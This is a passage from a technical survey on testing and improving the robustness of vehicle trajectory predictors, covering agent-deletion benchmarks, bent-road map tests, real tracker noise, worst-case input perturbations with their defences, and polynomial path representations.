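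They also found many cases in which a fault improved the prediction. Without a map, the retrained MotionCNN improved on about half of the tracks. They suggest that the networks had not learned the true relations between the road, the other agents and the path. Chance may also explain some of these cases, because a fault that moves a prediction slightly in a random direction will often move it closer to the recorded path. Large improvements are better evidence of a wrongly learned relation, so a tester should look at those scenes individually.

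### Deleting agents that should not matter

CausalAgents, the benchmark by Roelofs and colleagues, tests for such relations by deleting agents that people judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle. Reviewers watched 20-second Waymo recordings in a 3D view with camera images. They were told to mark every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including any they were unsure about. The marked agents were on average 28 m from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 m for all agents. Reviewers were more likely to mark cyclists than cars or pedestrians.

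Roelofs and colleagues deleted an agent by flagging its whole track as invalid. The average absolute change in minADE across six model versions was 0.145 m when they deleted all marked agents and 0.131 m when they deleted all unmarked ones. There are far more unmarked agents, however, and when they deleted only as many unmarked agents as there were marked ones, the change was 0.051 m.

In most scenes, the change was at most 0.1 m, but in some it exceeded 1 m, and it reached 8 m. In one of these scenes, the network no longer predicted the right turn that the ego vehicle took. In another, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks sometimes infer where the road is from parked cars instead of from the map. Sensitivity also increased when they kept training MultiPath++ long after its validation error had stopped falling,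 which suggests overfitting.

With more training data, a version of MultiPath++ became more accurate and less sensitive to the removal of the unmarked agents. Trained on 10% of the Waymo training set, it had a minADE of 1.222 m, which changed by an average of 0.448 m when those agents were removed. With half the data, the figures were 0.947 and 0.266 m, and with all of it they were 0.900 and 0.226 m. Most of the improvement came from increasing the data from 10% to half of the set.

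Randomly deleting stationary agents during training, each with a probability of 10%, requires no human labels and reduced the change from 0.226 to 0.183 m. For a differently trained version of MultiPath++, Roelofs and colleagues used human labels to delete only unmarked agents, which reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 m. Both methods also improved accuracy on clean data.

### Can the labels be trusted?

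Since one reviewer's mark was enough to keep an agent, the labels err toward keeping individual agents. They are less reliable for deleting many agents at once. Each parked car in a row may have no effect on the driver by itself, but the whole row narrows the street and makes the driver slow down. If the row is deleted, a faster predicted path may be right. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models and finding strange predictions than for setting a limit on how much change in a prediction is acceptable.

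In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) call the labels subjective but use them to test two other Waymo predictors, MTR and EDA. Deleting the agents marked as relevant changed the error by 62% for MTR and 73% for EDA, while deleting the unmarked ones changed it by 13% and 17%. In the 2022 tests, the effects were similar, at 26–42% for marked agents and 25–38% for unmarked ones. MTR and EDA thus distinguish agents that people consider relevant from other agents much better than the models tested in 2022.

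Jost and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much each agent helps or harms a prediction. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in a score when that agent is added to different subsets of the others. In five copies of MTR trained from different random starting points, the marked agents were only slightly more likely to help than expected by chance. Across five copies of QEANet, a nuScenes predictor, the agents that helped varied almost as much as if they had been picked at random.

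This comparison of QEANet copies uses no labels, so poor labels cannot explain the disagreement. But if an agent has almost no effect, random differences between copies will determine whether it appears to help or harm, so the disagreement is worrying mainly for agents with a large effect.

For QEANet, harmful agents cancelled out much of the benefit of the others. Its minADE was 1.116 m without any surrounding agents, 1.053 m with all of them and 0.961 m with only the helpful ones. The last figure is optimistic because Jost and colleagues used the true future to pick the helpful agents. The same selection improved MTR's minADE only from 0.700 to 0.695 m, while removing all surrounding agents raised it to 0.893 m. How much irrelevant agents harm accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model.

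### Bending the road

A map can be correct and still show a road shape that is rare in the training data. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, create such shapes by bending the roads in Argoverse 1. They turn the scene so that the car drives along the x-axis, then shift every map point sideways:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b))

The shift starts b = 5 m ahead of the car. The function f produces a single bend, two opposite bends, or a wavy road. For the wavy road,

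f(x) = γ₁ · (1 − cos(2πγ₂x))

With their example values, γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 0.017, the road swings 12 m to the side and back every 59 m.

A car can take a bend of radius R at up to about √(μgR), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is gravitational acceleration. The tightest part of the example road has a radius of 14.6 m, so with μ = 0.7 the limit is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If the recorded car was faster, Bahari and colleagues slow its history to that limit. The car's recorded future path no longer applies on the new road, so they count every off-road prediction as a failure.

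On the original roads, at most 2% of predictions failed. For each scene, Bahari and colleagues then searched for the bend that pushed most of the predicted path off the road. Failure rates rose to 63% for WIMP, 66% for LaneGCN and 82% for DATF, three of the leading open-source models at the time. A rule-based model that follows the lane centre never failed, so the roads were drivable. Because the search selected the most damaging bend for each scene, these are worst-case rates for the chosen set of shapes. When the bends were mild, LaneGCN failed in only 8% of scenes.

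The researchers searched 80,000 map sections from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where LaneGCN fails. The search did not show how common such places are. They suspect that the networks rely too much on the car's past motion. On these roads the bend starts ahead of the car, so only the map shows it.

Further training on a mixture of original and bent roads reduced LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to 46%, with no loss of accuracy on the original roads. A later traffic simulation model, *Path Diffuser* (2025), starts from candidate paths that follow the lanes. On bent roads, it stayed on the road better than the comparison models, which often continued straight.

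### Histories of unusual length

When an agent has just come into view, its history is shorter than the histories the model was trained on. Xu and Fu, in *Adapting to Length Shift* (2024), tested AgentFormer, a transformer, on nuScenes. When the model received four observations, as in training, its ADE for the best of five modes was 1.86 m. When it received two, its ADE rose to 2.26 m. A copy trained on two observations had an ADE of 2.02 m. By the calculation above, 0.24 m of the 0.40 m increase came from the unfamiliar length and at most 0.16 m from lost information.

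Xu and Fu traced the problem to two parts of the network. A transformer adds a code to each observation to mark its place in time, and AgentFormer gives the same moment a different code when the history is shorter. The network also rescales its internal values with settings learned at the original length, but the average and spread of those values are different for short histories.

Simply mixing history lengths in training reduced the error with two observations to 2.14 m but raised the error with four to 1.94 m. Xu and Fu's FlexiLength Network avoids this trade-off by using separate time codes and rescaling settings for short, medium and long histories, while sharing all other parameters. In training, the network is given the same track at all three lengths and learns to make predictions from the shorter versions match those from the longest. Its errors were 1.92 m with two observations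 and 1.83 m with four, lower than those of separate networks trained for each length. The main drawback is longer training.

They report similar gains for another transformer, HiVT, on Argoverse 1, but the set-up is unclear. They list a 30-step history and a 30-step horizon, which together exceed the 50 steps in a scenario.

### Rotation, mirroring and noise in training

Rotating the whole recording, including the map and future trajectories, trains a network to ignore compass direction. This doesn't help a network that already describes everything relative to the agent. It needs training with small random errors in the heading alone, because it uses the heading to align the scene.

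Mirroring turns left bends into right bends. This can correct an imbalance in the data, and such an imbalance may be why Bahari and colleagues saw more failures on left turns than on right ones. But mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so a predictor for US cities would learn the wrong side of the road from half of its examples. Mirroring makes more sense for a predictor that has to work in both Boston and Singapore, where cars drive on opposite sides.

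Training with position noise makes a network rely less on any single observation, but handling gaps or missing maps requires training on examples with observations or maps deleted. Too much noise can also hide real movement. If the noise is 0.3 m, a car that has drifted 0.3 m towards the next lane looks much like one that has not. The size of the noise and the share of faulty examples therefore need tuning on both clean and faulty data.

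### Predicting from real trackers and online maps

Simulated noise can be much too mild to represent real tracking errors. When Jost and colleagues added Gaussian noise at a level of 0.2 to nuScenes histories, the errors of two predictors changed by about 1%. LaPred's minADE rose by 56% to 84% when Xu and colleagues replaced the true tracks with the output of three camera systems. The studies tested different predictors, which may explain some of the gap, but real trackers also lose agents and report false ones, and Gaussian noise does not reproduce those errors.

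Scoring predictions from real tracks is harder because the tracker's agents are not already matched to those in the recording. Xu and colleagues pair agents that are within 2 m of each other at the moment of prediction. Standard error measures such as minADE then cover only the pairs, so a system that misses all the difficult agents may score well. Xu and colleagues therefore also use mAP_f, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed agents, false agents and paths that end more than 4 m from the true position. Wang and colleagues warn that the pairing can also distort the results, because a detection error can change which recorded path a prediction is scored against.

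Xu and colleagues replaced one input at a time to find which errors hurt prediction most. With true positions and identities, LaPred had an mAP_f of 0.757. The score fell only to 0.730 when a tracker had to link the true positions over time, but it fell to 0.198 with the best of the three camera systems. Finding the agents was therefore a much bigger problem than linking them, and a predictor cannot forecast the path of an agent that was never detected.

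AgentFormer performed worse with an unfamiliar map, built online from the car's own sensors, than with no map. Its mAP_f was 0.388 with the true map, 0.057 with no map and 0.034 with the online map. Further training on online maps raised the score to 0.361. LaPred recovered less, reaching 0.499 compared with 0.760 on the true map. Further training on the output of perception did not close the overall gap.

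Networks that combine perception and prediction did not solve the problem either. With UniAD's own tracks as input, LaPred had an mAP_f of 0.143, compared with 0.117 for UniAD, although UniAD had the lower minADE. In late 2024, *PPT* still described such networks as weaker than separate modules.

Recent work makes predictors more tolerant of bad tracks. *HiMAP* (2026) presents a fallback that uses past detections without knowing which belong to the same agent. On Argoverse 2, it did better than QCNet without tracks, even after QCNet had been trained with randomly hidden histories and reached a minFDE of 1.49 m. *SHARP* (2026) reports that its predictor still works well with simulated identity switches. *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a predictor with up to 60% of the history missing. It also notes that researchers have studied missing data much more for pedestrians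 than for vehicles.

The Oxford experiment by Da Silva Martins and colleagues compares several remedies on real tracker output. The errors below are minADE over 20 predictions.

| Remedy | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on clean tracks) | 1.57 m | 0.91 m |
| Smooth the tracks with a Kalman filter | 0.69 m | 0.76 m |
| Train on the tracker's output | 0.91 m | 0.72 m |
| Train with simulated drifting noise | 0.64 m | 0.60 m |
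| Also imitate a network that sees clean tracks | 0.56 m | 0.54 m |

Simulated noise worked better than the tracker's own output, perhaps because it can give a network new errors on every pass through the data. The Kalman filter needs no retraining and removed most of VISTA's extra error, so it is worth trying first. VISTA trained on clean tracks was also overconfident. The regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time, compared with 86% after the full remedy. These results come from pedestrians filmed by a fixed camera, and a moving car adds errors in the estimate of its own position.

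Recent methods give the predictor an uncertainty estimate for each part of an online map. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that this reduced HiVT's minADE on nuScenes by 8% and its miss rate by 22%. In *Uncertainty Matters* (2026), this information also helped consistently, but the true map still gave the lowest errors. The benefit depends on how the agent is moving, according to *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025), so testers should score turning and straight driving separately here too.

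## Worst-case input changes and training against them

Random tracking noise seldom shifts a track in the way that most increases prediction error. A worst-case test searches for the change to the input, within set limits, that makes the prediction as wrong as possible. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack, even when its only purpose is to test a predictor.

### The search and its limits

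The test is an optimisation problem. Write δ for the change to one agent's history. The tester looks for the δ that maximises

D(M(X + δ), Y)

under two conditions. No position may move by more than a distance r, and a real vehicle must be able to drive the changed path.

The error measure D is usually ADE or FDE. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) also maximised the average error in a single direction (left, right, forwards or backwards). A 2 m sideways error can make a car in the next lane seem to be changing lanes.

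The limit r keeps the agent's manoeuvre the same. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 m, which is about the room a car has on each side within its lane.

A path can stay within 1 m of the original and still be impossible to drive. Suppose a dataset records two positions per second, and a change shifts three successive positions 1 m forwards, 1 m back and 1 m forwards. The acceleration at the middle position changes by 4/0.5² = 16 m/s², while even a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Without physical limits on the changes, a test may mostly measure how a network responds to impossible inputs.

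A tester who has the network's parameters can calculate how the error depends on each position and adjust δ in small steps to increase it. Without the parameters, the tester can try many changes and keep the most harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the two approaches raised the error by similar amounts. Either way, the result is only a lower bound on the worst error, since a better search may find a larger one.

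### Two studies from 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on three datasets, with 100 scenes from each. On average, the search raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the predicted path was off by more than half a lane width on average. The table shows ADE on Apolloscape, an urban dataset, with a 3-second horizon.

| Predictor | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 m | 7.11 m |
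| GRIP++ | 1.97 m | 7.14 m |
| FQA | 2.37 m | 5.64 m |

FQA was the least accurate predictor on clean data but had the smallest error under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect.

Even shifts of at most 0.2 m raised ADE on Apolloscape by 86%. Attacks were less effective when one changed path had to distort every prediction for 3 seconds. ADE then rose by 142%, compared with 239% for a single prediction, and the average sideways error fell from 2.49 to 0.95 m. Duration matters because a planner receives new predictions several times a second and can correct a brief mistake. Removing half or all of the other agents made no clear difference, so the damage came mostly from changes to the attacked agent's own history.

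Zhang and colleagues took their physical limits from the data, allowing any speed, acceleration or jerk within three standard deviations of the average. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that such limits are too loose, because positions recorded twice a second give poor estimates of acceleration. The highest estimate in nuScenes is over 20 m/s². Their method first fits a smooth, drivable path through the recorded positions. It then searches over the car's acceleration and path curvature, which a simple vehicle model converts into positions.

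The table compares the searches on nuScenes, using the transformer AgentFormer with a map.

| Search | ADE | Share of undrivable paths |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 1.83 m | 0% |
| Search by Zhang and colleagues | 2.34 m | 10% |
| Same search with realistic limits | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Acceleration and curvature, latest state fixed | 2.23 m | 0% |
| Acceleration and curvature | 3.39 m | 0% |

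With realistic limits on the input changes, the older search barely raised AgentFormer's error. A better search raised it by 85% while keeping the paths drivable, so a tester who used only the older search would have overestimated the model's robustness. Much of that increase depended on changing the agent's latest position and motion. When the search could not change them, average displacement error (ADE) rose by only 22%.

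Cao and colleagues report overall increases of more than 50% in standard error measures and 37% in planning-aware ones. A planning-aware measure gives more weight to an agent's error if a small change in the agent's predicted path would strongly affect the ego vehicle's plan. The smaller increase suggests that part of the added error mattered little for planning.

Some of the attacks affected driving. In 150 simulated scenes, a rule-based planner under attack had 26 collisions when it followed a single 6-second plan and 12 when it replanned every half second. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react. In one case, the ego vehicle stopped unnecessarily and another vehicle hit it from behind, a collision that an attentive driver might have avoided.

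### Letting the future change too

These studies compare the prediction with the recorded future, which the agent may no longer be able to follow after the change to its history. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) avoid this by changing the history and the future together. They convert both into accelerations and curvatures, and let the search alter each acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. To keep the manoeuvre the same, they add a penalty for every position:

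−ln(0.9 − d)

Here d is the distance in metres from the original path. The penalty is 0.2 at 0.1 m and 4.6 at 0.89 m, and it grows without limit as d approaches 0.9 m. For future positions, d is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may arrive earlier or later but has to take nearly the same route.

The results also show that a search can fall far short of the worst case. Under the same limits, a search for the highest ADE reached 0.250 m, but a search for the highest FDE found a change that produced an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice as high.

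Schumann and colleagues also designed a missed-collision test. They searched for a future path in which the attacking car hits the ego vehicle, together with a history that barely changes the predictions, and dropped the limit on how far the future path may move. The largest shift in the history averaged 5 to 7 cm, and the accelerations were ordinary. The attacking car's altered path hit the ego vehicle in 72% of cases, but only 1.8% of the predicted paths did.

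ADE hardly changed, at 0.105 to 0.123 m compared with 0.115 m on clean data, because it compares predictions with the recorded future, which the car no longer follows. The error might not look alarming even when measured against the altered future, since an extra 2 m/s² moves a car by only about 1.4 m (½ · 2 · 1.2²) over the 1.2-second horizon. A shift of that size can still be enough to turn a near miss into a crash.

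This result is weaker evidence that the predictor was fooled. The history hardly changed, and the car turned a safe path into a collision mostly by what it did after the prediction, which no model could have predicted from the history. But the test does show that the predictor gave very little probability to a physically possible collision that a planner may need to account for.

### Newer tests and the role of the map

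*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked Trajectron++ and GRIP++ using only the predictors' outputs. An attack counted as successful if it shifted the predicted path by an average of more than 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthways while the changed history remained drivable. Without a map, 76% to 81% of attacks succeeded. When Trajectron++ had the map, the success rate on nuScenes fell from 78% to 41%.

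Li and colleagues also report that errors grew to between 1.9 and 4.2 times their clean values. The search looks for the smallest change that pushes the error past a threshold the tester chooses, such as an ADE of 7.5 m on nuScenes. A higher threshold would have given larger factors, so the success rates are more informative.

A map made Trajectron++ more accurate under attack, but not more stable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the attack roughly doubled its ADE both with the map (from 1.99 to 4.05 m) and without it (from 3.84 to 8.15 m). In the 2022 tests by Cao and colleagues, its ADE rose by 70% with and without the map. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, its error rose by 4.1 m with the map and 3.4 m without it, although they argue that a map makes a predictor less sensitive to changes in the history.

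How predictors compare under attack also depends on the roads. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT with input changes of at most 0.25 m that kept the trajectories drivable.

| Data | Predictor | Clean ADE | Attacked ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounD roundabouts | Trajectron++ | 0.116 m | 4.989 m |
| rounD roundabouts | ADAPT | 0.537 m | 0.655 m |
| Simulated left turns | Trajectron++ | 0.473 m | 0.663 m |
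| Simulated left turns | ADAPT | 1.169 m | 1.867 m |

On the roundabouts, Trajectron++ was far more accurate than ADAPT without the attack but far less accurate under it. On the left turns, it was more accurate both with and without the attack. Worst-case results from one type of road should therefore not be used to choose a predictor for another. Both 2026 studies used predictors published between 2019 and 2023, so their figures may not apply to newer designs such as MoCAR.

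A tester can also search for the worst map. The bent-road test on Argoverse 1 varies the shape of the road instead of δ, looking for the shape that puts the largest share of the predicted path off the road, with tyre grip as the physical limit. For a predictor that uses only relative positions, shifting the map 0.5 m to the left has the same effect as shifting every track 0.5 m to the right. The car's positioning system can cause this error without an attacker.

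### Checking a range of changes by sampling

A failed attack does not prove that a predictor is robust. *TrajPAC* describes how to gather evidence that small input changes are harmless in a given scene. It defines a predictor as robust in that scene if, after any change of up to r, every prediction stays within a distance s of the true future (label robustness) or of some path that the predictor could have output for the original input (pure robustness). In the main experiments, r was 3 cm per coordinate, and s was 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness.

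The method has four steps.

1. Draw many random changes within the limit and run the predictor on each.
2. Fit a linear function that estimates the prediction error from the changed coordinates. Record the smallest margin λ that covers the gap between estimate and actual error in every sample.
3. Find the highest value of the function within the limit and add λ.
4. If the result is below s, accept the predictor as robust in this scene. If it is higher, look for an actual change that breaks the requirement. If none turns up, the answer is unknown.

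The number of samples n depends on the history length H, the number of neighbouring agents N, the accepted error rate p and the accepted chance q that the guarantee is wrong:

n ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/q) + 2H(N + 1) + 1)

With eight past positions, five neighbours, and both p and q at 1%, the test needs 200 · (4.6 + 96 + 1) ≈ 20,300 samples. The time this takes depends on the predictor, and the slowest one in the study took about 20 hours for 10,000 samples.

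These settings guarantee, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of random changes produce an error more than λ from the linear estimate. The guarantee applies to one scene and one size of change. The remaining 1% could still include a serious failure, and an attacker does not choose changes at random. A single pedestrian's history has 16 coordinates, and the chance that a random change puts all 16 in the most harmful tenth of their ranges is 10⁻¹⁶, so the samples will almost certainly include no such change. The linear function still provides an estimate for these changes, and gradient-based attacks on two of the predictors found no failures in scenes that the method had accepted.

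In 15 pedestrian scenes, AgentFormer and another predictor, MemoNet, had almost the same average error on clean data (0.39 and 0.40 m), but *TrajPAC* reports actual violations of label robustness in 13 scenes for AgentFormer and two for MemoNet. The most influential positions were usually the pedestrian's own latest ones, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that attacks lose much of their effect if they cannot change the latest state.

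Some of these violations may be due to chance, because the predictors draw their paths at random. Over thousands of runs, an unlucky draw could exceed the 1 m limit even with an unchanged input. Repeating the test with r = 0 would show how often this happens. The experiments also counted only the best of 20 predicted paths, so a scene could pass even if most of its paths were poor.

### Smoothing the input

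Acceleration tends to change more often in attacked trajectory histories than in normal ones, and smoothing removes some of these changes. Zhang and colleagues tested smoothing on three predictors, using attacks that took it into account. Their strongest defence combined smoothing with random perturbations to the training data.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
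| Smooth every track at prediction time | −13% | +28% |
| Smooth only suspicious tracks | −12% | +6% |
| Smooth in training and use, with random perturbations in training | −26% | +11% |

Smoothing every track at prediction time makes predictions on normal tracks less accurate, because the network has never trained on smoothed tracks. Smoothing only suspicious tracks reduces this loss but requires a reliable detector. The best detection rule flagged 88% of attacked tracks and 27% of normal ones. If one track in 10,000 were attacked, only about one in 3,000 flagged tracks would be an attacked one.

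Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input can also make them less accurate when the input is clean. In the 2026 tests by Schumann and colleagues, it raised Trajectron++'s clean ADE on rounD from 0.116 to at least 0.300 m, although their abstract reports no loss of accuracy.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. For a predictor with parameters θ, it solves

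min over θ of Σ max over δ of D(M(X + δ), Y)

The sum is over the training examples, and δ must stay within the limits. At each step, the program searches for a harmful change to the current network's input, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on the changed input. As the network improves, the search has to find new weaknesses.

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that standard adversarial training works poorly on predictors that draw their paths at random. The randomness disrupts the search for worst-case inputs, so the model trains on weak attacks. Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its average during the search. The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method to a small version of AgentFormer. Errors are ADE for the best of five paths on nuScenes, with input changes of up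 to 0.5 m.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 m | 6.86 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.75 m | 5.44 m |
| Search without randomness | 2.61 m | 3.88 m |
| + penalty for unstable internal vectors | 2.29 m | 3.76 m |
| + clean examples | 2.23 m | 3.71 m |
| + generated drivable paths | 2.14 m | 3.69 m |

The better search for attacks accounts for most of the gain under attack. The other parts mainly restore accuracy on clean data. The penalty keeps the encoder's output for a changed history close to its output for the original. The clean examples give the network a stable target while the attacks keep changing, and the generated paths add variety that reduces overfitting.

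For the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73 m, and raised the error on unaltered inputs by less than 3%, from 1.86 to 1.91 m. When attacks could change the inputs by up to 1 m, the error under attack fell from 8.57 to 2.86 m. In simulation, attacks caused ten collisions when a planner used the original predictor and none when it used the retrained one.

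However, these attacks limited only how far each coordinate could move. With two positions per second, a limit of 0.5 m lets an attack change the acceleration along each axis by 8 m/s², and a limit of 1 m allows 16 m/s². Part of the gain may therefore be resistance to movements that no car could make. In their earlier study, Cao and colleagues found that training on their drivable attacks protected a predictor much better than training on attacks from the older search. They think this may be because the older attacks were unrealistic.

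In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train the network to learn the manoeuvre (straight, left or right) and the time headway to the vehicle in front, as well as the final path. The manoeuvre and headway each have their own part of the network's internal vector. If an attack makes a car that is going straight look as if it is turning left, training corrects the manoeuvre as well as the path, and gives the correction extra weight. The method is semi-supervised because manoeuvre and headway labels are available for only some scenes. Headway, for example, requires a visible vehicle in front.

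The table shows ADE for a predictor that uses part of LaneGCN. The mixed version trains on both clean and attacked scenes.

| Training | Argoverse 1, clean | Argoverse 1, attacked | Argoverse 2, clean | Argoverse 2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.43 m | 5.17 m | 0.79 m | 4.52 m |
| Standard adversarial | 1.67 m | 3.79 m | 1.06 m | 3.67 m |
| Semi-supervised | 1.75 m | 3.51 m | 1.20 m | 2.67 m |
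| Semi-supervised, mixed | 1.64 m | 3.73 m | 1.07 m | 3.33 m |

Across three datasets and three types of attack, the semi-supervised method reduced errors under attack by 26% to 73%. Error on clean data rose much more than with RobustTraj, by 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. Mixing in clean scenes limited these increases to 15% and 35%, but also weakened the protection. On Argoverse 2, the reduction in error under attack fell from 41% to 26%.

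Jiao and colleagues also tested the predictors on types of attack absent from their training. Training only on sideways attacks reduced the semi-supervised network's error under an attack on overall ADE from 5.16 to 4.02 m. Training on that attack directly reduced it to 3.24 m, so the protection from sideways training carries over only in part. All these attacks moved positions by up to 1 m, so the experiment provides little evidence about other faults, such as a missing map.

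### Why accuracy on clean data falls

Part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose one car keeps to its lane and another has started to change lanes, and their histories differ by at most 0.8 m. An attack that can move positions by 0.5 m can shift each history 0.4 m towards the other and make them identical. The predictor must then make the same prediction for both cars. If their true paths end 3.5 m apart, any single predicted path must end at least 1.75 m from one of them.

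More generally, suppose two histories are no more than 2r apart. If a single prediction has to stay within s of the true future under every allowed change, the triangle inequality requires

D(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ 2s

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two futures. If the futures are further apart than this, no predictor can meet the requirement for both. To withstand attacks of 0.5 m, a predictor must not rely on a sideways drift until it exceeds 1 m. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, that takes a full second, which the planner loses as warning time. A predictor can avoid the contradiction by outputting both futures as separate modes, but then the planner has to allow for both. Best-of-K scores hide this cost.

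The training process causes the rest of the loss in accuracy on clean data. If attacks make the history unreliable, the network may learn to ignore it. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completed handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise, it drew much the same digit whatever quarter it received. Better training can prevent much of the accuracy loss. Standard adversarial training raised the small AgentFormer's clean error by 0.70 m, but the complete method raised it by only 0.09 m and gave better protection.

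### Do worst-case changes matter for safety?

Deliberate attacks are probably very rare in traffic. The tests assume that a car can follow a calculated path to within centimetres, and the search for that path often uses the network's parameters and the future movements of surrounding traffic. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that many studies still assume full access to the predictor, although most automated driving systems do not give outsiders such access. However, attacks often carry over between predictors. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the changes designed for one predictor also raised the error of another.

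Ordinary errors are also unlikely to match the effect of a worst-case change by chance. For a predictor that responds linearly to small changes, a random change to n coordinates typically has 1/√n of the effect of the worst change of the same overall size. Eight past positions have 16 coordinates, so the typical effect is a quarter of the worst.

The best argument for worst-case testing is that it can find rare failures that would occur even without an attacker. A car that makes ten predictions a second for each of 20 agents makes 720,000 an hour. A failure that affects one prediction in a million would occur about every 83 minutes on average, although failures would come in clusters because successive predictions are similar. A test set with a few thousand scenes could easily contain none of these failures, while a search can find them directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacks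 reveal bad but realistic cases, because some normal tracks have the same uneven acceleration. Their detector flagged 27% of normal tracks, which supports this.

Whether to train against such cases is a separate decision. If a share f of inputs were as harmful as the attacks, adversarial training would reduce the average error only if

f > cost / (cost + gain)

where the cost is the added error on clean inputs and the gain is the reduction on attacked ones. For the full AgentFormer and changes of up to 0.5 m, this gives 0.05/(0.05 + 2.36), or about 2%. For the semi-supervised method on Argoverse 2, it gives 0.41/(0.41 + 1.85), or about 18%. Deliberate attacks will hardly be that common, so average accuracy does not justify the training. Fewer collisions might, since one missed collision can outweigh many small errors, but the engineer would have to demonstrate that with a planner and not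 with a lower ADE under attack.

A tester can check whether an attack has found a realistic weakness by looking for recorded histories that resemble the attacked ones. If the predictor also does badly on those recordings, the tester can add them to the test set as a new slice. If a large collection of drives contains nothing similar, fixing the weakness is less urgent than fixing errors on tracks that the car's perception system produces every day.

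## Model designs that generalise better

Training on perturbed data mostly protects a predictor against the kinds of perturbation it has trained on, but a change to the model's design can rule out some mistakes for every input. Engineers can build in assumptions that hold on every road, such as that vehicles move smoothly, so that the model has less to memorise. These assumptions are called inductive biases. With MoCAR's relative coordinates, for example, the network doesn't have to learn left turns separately for each compass direction.

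The risk is that the assumption also applies where it is false, and more training data cannot correct it there.

| Design | Built-in assumption | What the network still learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial paths | Paths and lanes are smooth curves | Where agents go and how fast | Lower accuracy on familiar data |
| Lane-relative coordinates | Agents move along lanes | Speeds, lane changes, reactions to others | Needs a correct map and the right lane |
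| Attention gating | Few agents influence any one agent | Which agents those are | May ignore an agent that matters |

### Writing a path as a polynomial

Most predictors receive a path as a list of positions, 50 of them for a 5-second history. A polynomial describes the same path with a few coefficients. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after 5 seconds. Its position is

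x(t) = 10t − t²

so two numbers replace 50. Yao uses an equivalent form, the Bernstein polynomial, which describes the curve by control points w₀ to w_N:

c(τ) = Σ C(N, n) · (1 − τ)^(N−n) · τⁿ · wₙ, summed over n = 0, …, N

Here τ is time scaled to run from 0 to 1, N is the degree of the polynomial and C(N, n) is the binomial coefficient. The path starts at the first control point and ends at the last. For the braking car, N = 2 and the control points are 0, 25 and 25 m. The last two are equal because the car has stopped by the end of the path. Rotating or shifting the control points rotates or shifts the whole path in the same way.

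Real paths need polynomials of a higher degree. Using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients, Yao found that degree 5 suits 5-second histories in both Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data. Describing such a history in two dimensions then takes 12 numbers instead of 100. For 8-second vehicle paths in Waymo's data, polynomials of degree 6 differed from the recorded positions by an average of 3.7 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm across it. Predictors make much larger errors, so the polynomial form hardly limits their accuracy. The few deviations of more than a metre came from faulty tracks.

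A smooth curve also filters noise, because it cannot follow every jump in the recorded positions. In an ordinary least-squares fit of six coefficients to 50 positions, an error in one position moves the curve at that point by an average of 6/50, or 12%, of the error. The curve filters less noise at its ends, and for the latest position, which matters most for prediction, it moves by about 52% of the error. For this reason, Yao avoids an ordinary fit and updates the control points with a Kalman filter as each measurement arrives.

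A polynomial path has no sudden jumps in position, speed or acceleration, but it can still be impossible to drive. For example, the path x(t) = 20t² is smooth but requires an acceleration of 40 m/s². Ruling out such paths requires a separate limit on acceleration.

### The EP model on unfamiliar data

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictor called Everything Polynomial (EP), which represents trajectory histories, the map and predicted paths as polynomials. Each lane segment becomes a cubic curve, so a straight lane gives the network the same input whether the dataset stores it as two points or twenty. This removes one of the format differences between Argoverse 2 and Waymo.

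For each mode, the network predicts an agent's position, velocity and acceleration 3 and 6 seconds ahead. Along each axis, these six values and the agent's current position determine the seven coefficients of a degree-6 polynomial. The predicted path therefore always starts at the agent's tracked position, but its initial speed may differ from the measured speed.

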